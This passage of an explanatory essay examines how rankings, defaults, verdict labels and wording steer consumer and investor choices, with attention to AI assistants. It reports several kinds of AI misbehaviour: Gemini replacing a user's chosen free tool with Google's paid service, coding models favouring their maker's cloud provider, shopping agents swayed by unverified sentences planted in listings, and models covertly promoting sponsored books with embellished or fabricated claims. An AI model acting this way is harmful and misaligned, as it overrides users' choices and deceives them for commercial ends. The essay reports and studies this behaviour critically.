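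Travellers might also click near the top because they take a high position as a sign of quality. Ursu tested this using the ads for unnamed, discounted hotels that Expedia often inserted in the fifth, eleventh, seventeenth and twenty-third places. Each ad pushed the hotels below it down the page without changing their rank among the hotels. If travellers had followed the ranking only as advice about quality, the ads should have made no difference. But they clicked less on hotels that an ad had pushed down, so the effort of looking further seems to matter by itself.

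The effect is fairly small in money. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates it at an average of $1.92 per position, for hotels that cost about $160 a night, and notes that studies without random ordering had produced higher estimates. Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and a disproportionate number of them ended in a booking. The data therefore exclude people who glanced at the list and left, who may have behaved differently.

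Ordering can also help people. In the dissertation, Ursu estimated that ranking hotels by how well they suit travellers would be worth an average of $28.69 per traveller, with at least 40% of the benefit coming from less searching. If an assistant shuffled its answers to avoid favouring anyone, its users would lose this kind of benefit.

### Robinhood's "Top Movers" list

One of Robinhood's lists had unusual rules that help researchers in much the way that shuffling the list would have. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used records of how many Robinhood customers held each stock between May 2018 and August 2020. Customers tended to buy the same few stocks. On an average day, ten stocks accounted for 35% of net buying on Robinhood, compared with 24% among small investors in general.

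The app may have caused this crowding by drawing its users' attention to the same stocks. But it may also have attracted people who would chase exciting stocks anywhere, since about half of its customers were first-time investors.

Barber and colleagues first studied outages at Robinhood. On 2 March 2020, its customers could not trade for nearly the whole day, while customers of other brokers could. Small investors' share of all trades fell by 0.7 percentage points across the market. In the 50 stocks likely to be attracting the most attention, it fell by 4.9 points, more than a quarter of its usual level. Two shorter outages produced similar patterns. Robinhood's customers were therefore unusually active in attention-grabbing stocks, but an outage removes the app and its customers together, so we can't tell which was responsible.

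Robinhood's "Top Movers" list provides better evidence about the app itself. It showed the 20 stocks whose prices had risen or fallen most since the previous day's close, so a stock that had fallen 30% could appear above one that had risen 25%. Most financial websites list gainers and losers separately and tend to display the gainers more prominently. If lists direct attention, Robinhood customers should buy big losers about as eagerly as big gainers, while other small investors should prefer the gainers.

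Barber and colleagues found that, among small investors in general, a stock that had fallen sharply got about 133 fewer net purchases than a rising stock with the same rank. A rising stock would lose roughly as many by dropping ten places. But Robinhood customers bought the falling stocks slightly more than the rising ones.

Another of the list's rules makes it less likely that Robinhood simply had more bargain hunters, who like to buy whatever has just fallen. Robinhood excluded companies worth less than $300 million, so a $310 million company could appear on the list but a similar $290 million company could not. Bargain hunters have no obvious reason to care about that cutoff. Yet when Barber and colleagues compared companies just above and just below it after similar price changes, they found that purchases jumped above it. They found no jump at $250 million, where Robinhood had no rule.

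This is good evidence that the list changed what people bought, but Barber and colleagues did not have the lists that customers saw and had to reconstruct them from price changes. Their comparison at the cutoff also covers only small companies with large price moves, and the list may have mattered less for well-known companies.

They also measured what happened to the stocks that customers rushed into. Each day they took the 0.5% of stocks with the largest percentage rise in Robinhood holders, about nine stocks. Over the next 20 trading days, these had an average abnormal return (return relative to the market) of -4.7%. More intense rushes were followed by worse returns. When the number of holders had grown by at least 750% in a day, the average was -19.6%, although there were only 45 such cases.

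We don't know how much money people lost because of the list. The -4.7% figure doesn't measure those losses, because customers also heard about stocks in the news and on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, and 73% of the surges on Robinhood coincided with surges among small investors in general. The records also count holders without following individuals, so we can't see when each buyer sold. The figure also doesn't describe the typical Robinhood customer, because Barber and colleagues could not reliably distinguish the performance of customers' holdings as a whole from that of standard benchmarks.

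### Experiments by financial regulators

Regulators have built mock trading apps to try to isolate the effects of single features. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) describes an experiment in which 2,430 Canadians each received $10,000 in pretend money to invest in up to six invented stocks. Prices changed over seven simulated weeks, and participants could trade between weeks. They earned more if their portfolios ended up worth more, which gave them a reason to trade carefully.

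One group earned points of negligible value for buying or selling and made 39% more trades than the control group. Another group saw a list of the most traded stocks. They did not trade more often overall, but they were 14% more likely to buy and sell the listed stocks. The points had no such effect on which stocks people traded. A brokerage that checked only how often its customers trade would therefore miss the list's effect.

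The Ontario Securities Commission told regulators to consider whether features like these resemble recommendations, which in law depends mostly on how the features come across. Its second experiment, *Gamification Revisited* (2024), tested 3,509 people with the same kind of mock app but promoted particular stocks in three ways. One group saw a feed of invented social media posts, with comments such as "Boodl has been killing it these last few weeks". Another saw a table showing how many people had bought and sold each stock. A third could see and copy the trades of a "high performing" user.

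The feed raised the share of trading that went to the promoted stocks by 12%, and copy trading raised it by 18%. The table had no measurable effect, even though it showed at least 1,000 people trading each promoted stock and at most 600 trading any other. This result seems at odds with the 14% effect of the earlier list. One possible reason is that the table contained all six stocks, so people had to compare the numbers themselves, while a top-traded list picks out the popular stocks. The experiments were not designed to test that explanation.

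Participants had only six stocks to choose from and could easily look at all of them, so the posts and the trader's example probably worked more by giving people a reason to like a stock than by making it visible. In the examination model's terms, they raised the stock's appeal. This difference matters for assistants because they usually give a reason for each option they name.

Another group, who saw a leaderboard ranking their weekly returns against those of other users, made 14% fewer trades than the control group. This surprised the researchers and suggests that features that sound alike can have quite different effects.

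Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested four features (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024, *Digital engagement practices*). The FCA says more than 9,000 consumers took part. One group saw prices that flashed red and green, and another saw a leaderboard of traders. A third got a pop-up notification every 15 seconds, with messages such as "Is it time to buy or sell? Company F had recent gains!" The fourth could earn points for buying, which increased their chance of winning £10.

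Notifications increased the number of trades by 11%, and points with a prize draw increased it by 12%. The prize draw was worth a tenth of a penny per participant on average, so a sensible investor would have ignored it. Flashing prices and the leaderboard had no statistically significant effect on the number of trades across the whole sample, although people with low financial literacy responded to them more than others did.

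Notifications raised the proportion of trades in risky investments by 8% and the points raised it by 6%, but none of the four features left people with significantly riskier portfolios at the end. The notifications promoted only company shares, not the safer funds, so they also influenced which products people noticed. None of the features gave people information that could have improved their trading.

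Evidence from real trading gives some support to the notification result. Gathergood and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moss, which found that trading on Robinhood rose by 25% immediately after customers received notifications of price moves of 5% or more.

### Real customers' records

The FCA later checked whether real customers showed the same pattern. *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025; FCA Occasional Paper 66) examined the records of 176,159 investors at several large British trading apps, covering seven months between November 2021 and November 2022. The researchers sorted the apps by how many digital engagement practices they used, with zero or one as low, two to four as medium and five or more as high.

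The median customer of a high-feature app made seven times as many trades as the median customer of a low-feature app. The experiments also found that features increase trading, but the effects they measured are far too small to explain this gap. Even if five features each raised trading by 12%, together they would raise it by only about 76%. Features may do more over months of use than in a short experiment, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses these apps and what the apps sell. Customers of the high-feature apps were younger on average, and more of them were men.

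They were also more likely to suffer a large loss, which the researchers defined as more than 2% of their income over the period. About 10% did, compared with 7% on low-feature apps. After adjusting for age, gender and how long customers had held their accounts, Gathergood and colleagues put the difference at 4.8 percentage points. But only 4% of customers on medium-feature apps had a large loss, so large losses did not become steadily more common as features increased. Those customers had small portfolios, which probably made large losses less likely.

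Almost all of the poorer performance was tied to cryptoassets such as Bitcoin and contracts for difference, two risky products that only high-feature apps in the sample sold. Contracts for difference are bets on the price of an asset, usually for much more than the customer has put down. Customers bet twenty times their stake on 40% of these contracts, and at that level a 5% price move against them can wipe out the stake. After the researchers accounted for both products, the difference in large losses shrank to 0.8 points, and the difference in returns from completed trades was no longer statistically significant.

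The products may have caused the harm, with the design of the apps incidental to it. But the design may also have encouraged people to try the products, in which case adjusting for the products hides part of the harm the design caused. The records are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Gathergood and colleagues make no causal claim. They had asked the firms for the results of any tests the firms had run on these features, but none had run any by the end of 2022.

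Like the experiments, Occasional Paper 66 therefore found that people trade more where there are more of these features, but it does not confirm that the features cause the extra trading. The experiments remain the better evidence of causation, even though they used pretend portfolios.

### Highlighting a fact about an option

A display can also emphasise a particular fact about every option without promoting any one of them. In October 2004, a branch of a Chinese brokerage redesigned the page where online customers saw their shares. The new page showed what customers had paid for each share and how much they had gained or lost, with gains in red and losses in blue. Customers could already find this information in three clicks.

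*The Impact of Salience on Investor Behavior* (Frydman and Wang, 2020) used the change as a natural experiment to study the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained value more readily than shares that have lost it. The branch's customers who traded by phone or in person did not use the new page, so they served as a comparison group. The redesign increased the disposition effect by 17%.

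The working paper, Frydman and Wang (2017), *The Impact of Salience on Investor Behavior*, gives a slightly higher estimate of 20%. Before the change, online customers had a 7.4% probability of selling winning shares and a 2.5% probability of selling losing shares, a gap of 4.9 percentage points. Afterwards the gap was 5.9 points. Customers who traded by phone or in person showed no similar increase, and the two groups had followed parallel trends before the change.

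Assignment to the two groups was not random, so something else could have affected online traders at the same time. It is also hard to say which part of the new page mattered. Frydman and Wang note that colour alone can affect trading and that some customers may have taken the new display as advice. The page included a "break-even price", and a customer could easily think that selling above it was the right thing to do.

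An assistant makes a similar choice when it decides what to say about each fund in a list. Barber and colleagues cite research in which showing index funds' past performance led investors to prefer funds with high fees, and other research in which displaying costs prominently led investors to prefer cheaper funds. An assistant can therefore order the funds fairly and still steer users by choosing which column to bold.

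### What gets into an assistant's answer

Leaving options out is the most powerful way an assistant can order them. Malthouse and colleagues compared language models' lists of brands with market research on how readily each brand comes to mind, and found only limited evidence that the models name the most famous ones. Carnival and Royal Caribbean, the two best-known cruise lines, ranked near the top, but Disney's cruise line was almost absent, while the much less familiar Viking was prominent. For drills and hiking jackets, the models favoured expensive brands over mass-market ones.

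The number of Google searches for a brand was the best predictor of its prominence in the lists, followed by the amount of online discussion about it. Once Malthouse and colleagues accounted for these, advertising spending made little difference. These are only correlations across 82 brands. Popular interest may lead models to name a brand, or both may reflect something else, such as product quality.

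The order of brands was quite stable in some categories. Among the five drill brands the models always named, DeWalt consistently ranked highest, followed by Milwaukee and Makita. If users pay more attention to the first brand named, an advantage like this adds up over millions of conversations.

Position probably matters less in a short reply than on a long results page, since people can read five names in a few seconds. In one experiment, placing sponsored books first in a chat had little effect. But if an assistant writes three paragraphs about each of five products, readers may pay hardly any attention to the last product.

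The products in a consumer assistant's answers are much less stable than those brand lists. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions that people had asked chatbots. In September 2026 they asked each one three times on the public websites of ChatGPT and Gemini, and in Google Search, which often shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview. Of the 836 answers they collected, 700 recommended at least one product or brand.

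The overlap between two answers is the number of products that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. If two answers name five products each and share two, the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. For repeated questions, the average overlap was 0.42 for AI Overviews, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.18 for ChatGPT. Asking ChatGPT the same question again changed the products about as much as asking Google instead. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the method counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

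The contrast with the drill lists may have several causes. Malthouse and colleagues asked for brands, and a model can name DeWalt every time while choosing a different DeWalt drill. They also sent their questions through developer APIs with web search turned off. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested developer APIs with search turned on and found that they cited largely different websites from the public versions of the same assistants. The brand lists may therefore be a poor guide to what shoppers see.

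### From a position to a verdict

Assistants often list products and also say which one is best. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted how often this happened in the answers that contained a recommendation.

| Feature of the answer | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls at least one product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
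| Groups products by category | 71% | 65% | 44% |
| Asks the user a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

The figures for "best" overstate how often an answer had a single winner, because they include labels such as "best budget phone" as well as "best overall". ChatGPT's first-person statements are more striking. When asked which phone has the best camera, it replied "my pick right now is" and named an iPhone. Google's AI Overview named an Oppo phone as "widely rated as the best overall camera phone". Both answers single out one product, but Google's attributes the judgement to reviewers, whose reviews a user could in principle check.

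The audit covered only general questions about physical products, sent from the Netherlands without logging in, and Google produced a usable overview for only 134 of 351 searches. An assistant with information about the user might answer differently. Even so, the gap between 79% and 7% is too large to be due to chance in the sample. It suggests that the companies have considerable freedom over how firmly their assistants make recommendations.

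When the researchers asked the same question three times, the answers disagreed about whether to call anything "best" in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the system. The products named often change too, so confident wording is a poor guide to whether the system would give the same answer again.

A verdict such as "Best overall" is closer to a recommendation than a position in a list is, because it states a judgement. A fund can be listed first because of its name, its fee or chance, and the reader has to guess which. "Best overall" implies that somebody compared the options on everything that matters and found this one the best. If nobody did, the label is misleading in a way that an unexplained first place usually isn't.

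Position and verdicts probably also influence people differently. In Expedia's random lists, position affected which hotels travellers looked at but not what they thought of a hotel afterwards. A verdict bears directly on that opinion. It also gives users a reason to stop reading, so they are less likely to look at the other options. In the example with two equally appealing funds, suppose a "best overall" label on the first fund raises its appeal from 0.4 to 0.6 and cuts the chance of looking at the second from 0.5 to 0.3. The first fund's chance of being chosen then rises from 36% to 54%, and the second's falls from 20% to 12%. These numbers are invented, and neither audit measured what people bought, so the real size of the effect is unknown.

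When an assistant calls a fund "best overall", it also chooses the criteria, which users do themselves when they ask for funds in order of fee. The assistant must decide how much weight to give fees, past performance and the size of the fund company, and it rarely explains how it did so. A retired user and a 25-year-old might weigh these very differently.

Not every label does this. "Lowest fee of the five" is a fact that the user can check, and it leaves the user to decide how much the fee matters. "Best for beginners" is a judgement, but it specifies the intended user. If a user asks an assistant to rank five funds from best to worst, the top fund needs no label because its position already shows the assistant's judgement.

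## Defaults and choices made for the user

A default takes effect even if the user does nothing, whereas a user who reads that a fund is "best overall" still has to act on it. Someone who asks an assistant to invest $200 a month in an index fund hasn't said which fund or account to use, which day of the month to invest, or what to do with the dividends. The assistant has to make these choices, and most users will probably keep them.

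### Why people keep defaults

Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* gives three explanations for why people keep defaults: ease, endorsement and endowment. Keeping a default takes no effort, while switching takes a decision and sometimes a form. People may also read the default as what their employer or bank thinks they should do. And they may come to regard the default as already theirs, so giving it up feels like a loss. An employee already in a pension plan sees leaving it as losing savings, while one outside the plan sees joining as losing pay.

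Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt out of something with people who had to opt in. On average, the default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices, the share of people who ended up with an option was 27 percentage points higher when it was the default. These figures measure the difference between opposite defaults, so the effect of a default compared with a neutral question is presumably smaller.

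The effect also varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 comparisons, unclear in ten and negative in two. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and they worked better when they conveyed endorsement or made the option look like the status quo.

Researchers disagree about whether nudges in general work at all, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. A 2022 meta-analysis of many kinds of nudge reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Bakdash and Marusich, in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, replied that low and negative results seemed to be missing from its data. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), Szászi and colleagues corrected for publication bias and got an average of -0.01. Maier and colleagues also found no evidence of an overall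 effect, although PsyPost quotes them as saying some nudges might still be effective. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a newer synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that found an average indistinguishable from zero after correction.

These averages are weak evidence about defaults because they pool defaults with very different interventions. Data Colada argues that both the original average and the corrected ones are meaningless for roughly this reason. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their data for missing studies, those studies seemed to have larger effects, and adjusting for them raised the estimate to 0.80. They warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. It seems safe to conclude that defaults often have a substantial effect, but not that an assistant's default will change what 27 in every 100 users choose. Their search for studies ended in May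 2017, before today's assistants existed.

### Defaults as advice

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) studied the endorsement explanation in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, using organ donation and retirement saving. Some participants acted as policymakers and chose a default. Those who were willing to donate their organs, and who thought other people should too, were more likely to make donation the default. Participants who learned that a policymaker had made donation the default thought that the policymaker was more likely to be a donor and to believe that people ought to donate.

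*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* repeated three of the four experiments with 602 Americans, adding a condition with no default, and got the same results. Of the two defaults, enrolling and not enrolling, people saw not enrolling as closer to having no default. So an assistant that buys something unless told otherwise will probably seem to be giving more advice than one that waits for instructions.

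People can also use defaults deliberately in conversation. In *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*, McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2021) asked students to imagine arranging lunch with a friend and assigned them a favourite of two restaurants. The students could text that they would be at restaurant X unless the friend preferred Y, or the reverse. About 88% chose the message that made their assigned favourite the default. An assistant's message "I'll use Fund A unless you'd like a different one" has the same structure.

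It is reasonable to follow a default if the person who set it knows more than you and wants what you want. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that default effects can partly be rational because people who set defaults tend to convey useful information by their choice. But this depends on shared interests. McKenzie, Leong and Sher describe a repeated game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which one player set a default for another. The setters chose the most helpful default 98% of the time when the players' interests matched, but only 56% of the time, close to random, when their interests conflicted.

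Some defaults act as silent recommendations, but not all do. A user who sees that an assistant has preselected a fund may well take this as advice, and under an objective test like the one brokerage regulators use, that counts towards calling it a recommendation. But users may also keep a default simply because changing it is a nuisance. And if a user never notices the default, they can't take it as advice, so the assistant has made the choice without recommending anything.

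Michaelsen and Sunstein reviewed experiments in which people were told about defaults, and concluded in 2023 that disclosure generally leaves the effect of a default intact. This suggests that defaults do not work only because people fail to notice them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues told people that a hypothetical directive about end-of-life care contained a default, either before they filled it in or afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The default still influenced them. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues told participants about the likely influence of a default contribution to climate protection, its purpose, or both. None of these disclosures noticeably weakened the default's effect.

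This is good news for designers of well-meant defaults, who can disclose them with little loss of effect. It is less reassuring for users of a commercial assistant, who may keep a poor default even after reading a notice about it. However, these experiments disclosed purposes that most people would approve of. Telling users that a default was chosen to help the climate supports the implied advice. They may react quite differently if told that it was chosen because a seller paid, since that undermines the advice.

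### Preferences the user did not state

A user who says "I need a chef's knife" hasn't said whether they want a cheap knife or a good one. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 language models choices between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. Some requests included a detail suggesting indulgence, such as having earned a small reward, and others included one suggesting thrift, such as a routine replacement. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the detail suggested indulgence as when it suggested thrift.

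When a request didn't indicate whether the shopper was thrifty or indulgent, the models' choices were on average 2.8 times closer to their choices for the indulgent shopper than to those for the thrifty one. By default, they chose as if for someone fairly willing to spend. Sun and colleagues did not connect this to anyone's commercial interests, and the premium products were better. But a user with little money would have to mention it to get a different answer, and may not realise that.

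A shopping assistant may also fill in the seller and the payment method. If the user has connected one card, the assistant will presumably use it, even if another card the user has offers a better reward. A final approval screen that shows which card will be charged makes the card easy to correct, but it helps less with a poor choice of seller.

### Cloud providers in generated code

Programmers leave even more choices to assistants. An app that converts speech to text needs a service to do the conversion, and an assistant asked to write the app usually has to pick one. Switching services later can mean rewriting code, moving data and learning another company's system.

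*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai et al., 2025) examined 591,083 responses from seven models across 30 kinds of programming task. The models mostly used services from Google and Amazon. The median score was 0.80 on a scale from 0, where a model uses all providers equally, to 1, where it uses only one. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs. DeepSeek is a Chinese company with no obvious reason to promote Google, so a model's strong preference for a provider is not by itself evidence of its developer's self-interest. The models' training data may contain more code that uses Google.

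Some models also replaced services the user had already chosen. One of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service instead. This is worse than choosing a service when the user hasn't specified one, because it overrides the user's choice.

To separate self-preference from popularity, *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf et al., 2026) compares ten models from companies with ties to a cloud provider with three from companies without such ties. Every model received the same 20 kinds of task, each of which several providers could handle. If a Google model picks Google 50% of the time and the unaffiliated models pick it 35%, the measured bias is 15 percentage points.

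Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own side when they wrote a single piece of code. The bias usually grew when a model worked as an agent, building a ten-file project in several steps.

| Model | Affiliated provider | Bias in single pieces of code | Bias as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
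| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |

Listing the alternative providers in the request did not reliably reduce the bias. Early choices also tended to stick. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, it chose Google 90.3% of the time in later files that had no technical need to use the same provider. Four of the five models that Catal and colleagues could compare stuck with their own provider much more than unaffiliated models stuck with that provider on the same tasks. This suggests that a preference for dealing with one company, which many programmers share, is not the whole explanation.

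Catal and colleagues warn that none of this shows intent or explains how the bias arises. Training on a company's own documentation could produce it unintentionally. Still, a programmer who accepts the first file may unknowingly choose a cloud provider for the whole project.

Existing code can override an agent's default choices. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) found that four coding agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs on projects that gave them no example to follow. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed the code, again in 359 of 360 runs. That looks much better than Gemini's treatment of Dragonfly, but the test covered conventions that benefit no company, such as how to name a field. The result still suggests that agents can follow an earlier choice almost every time when they recognise it as one.

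### Shopping agents and the cues that sway them

When a user delegates a whole purchase to an agent, the user may see only the product that arrives, not the alternatives. Whatever sways the agent then determines what the user gets. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ABxLab, a test that alters web pages before an agent reads them. In more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, an agent opened two similar products in an online shop and put one in the cart. The researchers varied which product the agent viewed first and added short sentences to the listings, such as a claim that the product was a best seller.

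Many of the choices depended mainly on ratings. OpenAI's o4-mini was 81 percentage points more likely to choose the higher-rated product. When the ratings were equal, the models often chose by price, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93 points. Neither preference is unreasonable if the user has given no other instructions, although ratings are a rough guide to quality. Choosing by order is harder to justify, but GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product it viewed nearly every time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the second.

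The added sentences also made GPT-4o 31 points more likely to choose a product, and 62 points more likely when price and rating were equal. Thirty people who chose between the original pairs shifted by only about 10 points. The human sample was small and newer agents have since replaced those tested, so the exact ratio between the two effects doesn't mean much. Some of the added sentences also gave good reasons to buy, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free".

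A single line about the user greatly changed these results. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the effect of the sentences nearly disappeared. When they said that the user had a tight budget, price dominated. The agents' response to each remark was almost all-or-nothing. This is better than ignoring the remark, but it could also go wrong, because someone on a tight budget may still want to avoid a coffee machine that breaks in a month.

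Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of influence in dollars. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. That increase is what the sentence is worth to the seller. On a $130 pair of headphones, a strong best-seller claim was worth about $17 with GPT-4o.

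This measure distinguishes between sentences that seem equally persuasive when prices are equal. GPT-4o chose headphones with only a few left in stock 95% of the time at equal prices, but stopped choosing them once they cost 1.6% more. The results below are for three models that almost never paid 10% extra for an identical product.

| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
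|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

Claude Sonnet's low figures partly reflect how sharply it reacts to any difference in price. The endorsement by audio experts was worth only 1.9% to GPT-4o when it appeared on a coffee machine, so the model took some account of relevance. But the agents had to accept every claim without verifying it, and the trials covered only six pairs of products in each of two categories.

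In these experiments the seller steers the assistant, whereas a coding model that favours its maker's cloud steers the user. Either way, the user may end up with the wrong product and can't tell from it which happened. The remedies differ because an operator can correct its own model's bias but can't rewrite every listing on the internet, so it has to make the agent harder to sway. The shop is a third source of influence because it decides the order of the products. Buecheler and colleagues found that first place was worth at most 3.2% to the price-sensitive models but 14% to GPT-4o mini.

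The two kinds of steering aren't perfectly distinct. If an operator knows that its agent will pay almost 20% extra for an unverified endorsement and does nothing about it, it's hard to blame only the seller.

### Robinhood's agent accounts

Robinhood (2026) announced on 27 May that customers could connect their own AI agents to its brokerage. The agent trades in a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. At launch it could trade only shares, with options, crypto and other products to follow. Customers get a notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood also introduced a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit that the customer sets.

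According to lawyers writing on LexBlog, a customer who connects an agent to Robinhood lets it see the balances, positions and order history in all of their accounts, even though it can trade in only one. The customer can review each trade beforehand or let the agent trade without asking. If it trades without asking, the agent might consider fifty companies and buy shares in one, and the customer would first hear of the purchase from a notification and never hear about the other forty-nine companies.

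Robinhood disclaims nearly all responsibility for what the agent does. It says in its disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders. It also says that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. Customers can therefore get help after a suspicious trade, but these statements give them no assurance beforehand that the agent is impartial.

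House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins on 23 June with concerns that AI agents might rely on conflicted information or favour particular financial products. They asked for written answers by 31 July to 13 questions, including whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents will have to act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts. They also encouraged the SEC to return to the issues in its abandoned 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest.

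The broker's duties are hard to determine because the main federal duty depends on a recommendation. An agent that buys a share without asking may never send the customer anything that reads as a suggestion. Robinhood can say that it recommended nothing, and the developer can say that it isn't a broker. The lawyers on LexBlog think the SEC may settle such questions case by case through enforcement, which could mean years of litigation. It would be odd if customers had less protection when an agent buys a share without asking than when it recommends one.

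### When a default is easy to defend

A default is easier to defend if the user can see it. In the index-fund example, the assistant could say, "I've picked a fund that charges 0.03% a year. Several others track the same index." Two sentences are enough to show the user that there was a choice. Doing this for every detail would be tiresome, since hardly anyone needs to know, for example, why the assistant chose the 3rd of the month over the 4th.

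How hard a default will be to change later helps to decide which details deserve a mention. Switching funds takes one message before the first purchase, but after ten years, selling a fund that has gained value may mean a large tax bill. Similarly, a cloud provider is easy to replace when a project has one file and hard to replace when it has ten. For choices like these, the assistant has good reason to ask before it acts. Robinhood has customers decide during setup whether to approve each card purchase, which is better than burying the option in a settings page.

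The most important test of a default is probably whether it fits what the user has said. If someone asks for the cheapest fund, an expensive default is indefensible even if the assistant announces it, because many people will keep it anyway. The same is true of replacing a free tool the user has already chosen. If the user has said nothing, the assistant has to guess what they would want, and a guess that favours the operator or a paying seller deserves more suspicion. Robinhood's agents can use only their own virtual card unless the customer changes this. Few customers will look at that setting, but it is easy to defend because it limits the damage an agent can do, and hardly anyone who gives software a card would want the opposite.

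## Wording, omissions and questions in conversation

A user who rejects an assistant's default fund may ask how it compares with another fund. The assistant could write four enthusiastic sentences about the default, covering its long record and well-known manager, and then add that the other fund also tracks the S&P 500. Everything in the reply may be true, and the user can see both funds, but the reply gives reasons to buy only the default.

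Shops have always written flattering descriptions, but an assistant can tailor its description to something the user has mentioned, such as a favourite author or a fear of losing money, and can answer the user's doubts one by one. The questions it chooses to ask can also steer the user.

### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) separated the effect of wording from that of position. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, although no publisher had paid. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and someone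 choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

Participants used one of five versions of the shop. In the search version, they typed a query and saw ten books per page, with two sponsored books at the top. The other versions had a chat assistant that found five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The assistant ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2. In the chat placement version, the sponsored book came first but every book kept its catalogue description. In the chat persuasion version, the model wrote its own descriptions and had instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book without telling them it was doing so.

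The last two versions varied how open the persuasion was. In one, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label. In the other, the model had to persuade without anyone noticing and keep its descriptions similar in length.

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Detection accuracy is the average score across all participants.

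| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Placement alone moved choices very little. The search result is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the chat placement result is above chance but not significantly above search. The chat placement and chat persuasion versions used the same interface, so the large gap between them, 34 points, comes from what the model wrote. In the examination model's terms, the sales pitch raised the sponsored book's appeal.

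All five models were persuasive. In the chat persuasion version, the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, the differences between models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### How the models sold the books

Salvi and colleagues catalogued eleven strategies in the models' descriptions, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. The table gives examples of seven, based on the researchers' coding guide. The last column gives the percentage-point difference between how often each strategy appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and of other books in the chat persuasion version.

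| Strategy | Example | Sponsored minus other books |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | "An absolute masterpiece" | +96 |
| Personalisation | "Exactly the kind of slow-burn romance you described" | +65 |
| Embellishment | An unverifiable claim that critics consider the book a must-read | +43 |
| Social proof | "A beloved modern classic" | +33 |
| Hard fabrication | Giving a book rated 3.6 a rating of 4.5 | +3 |
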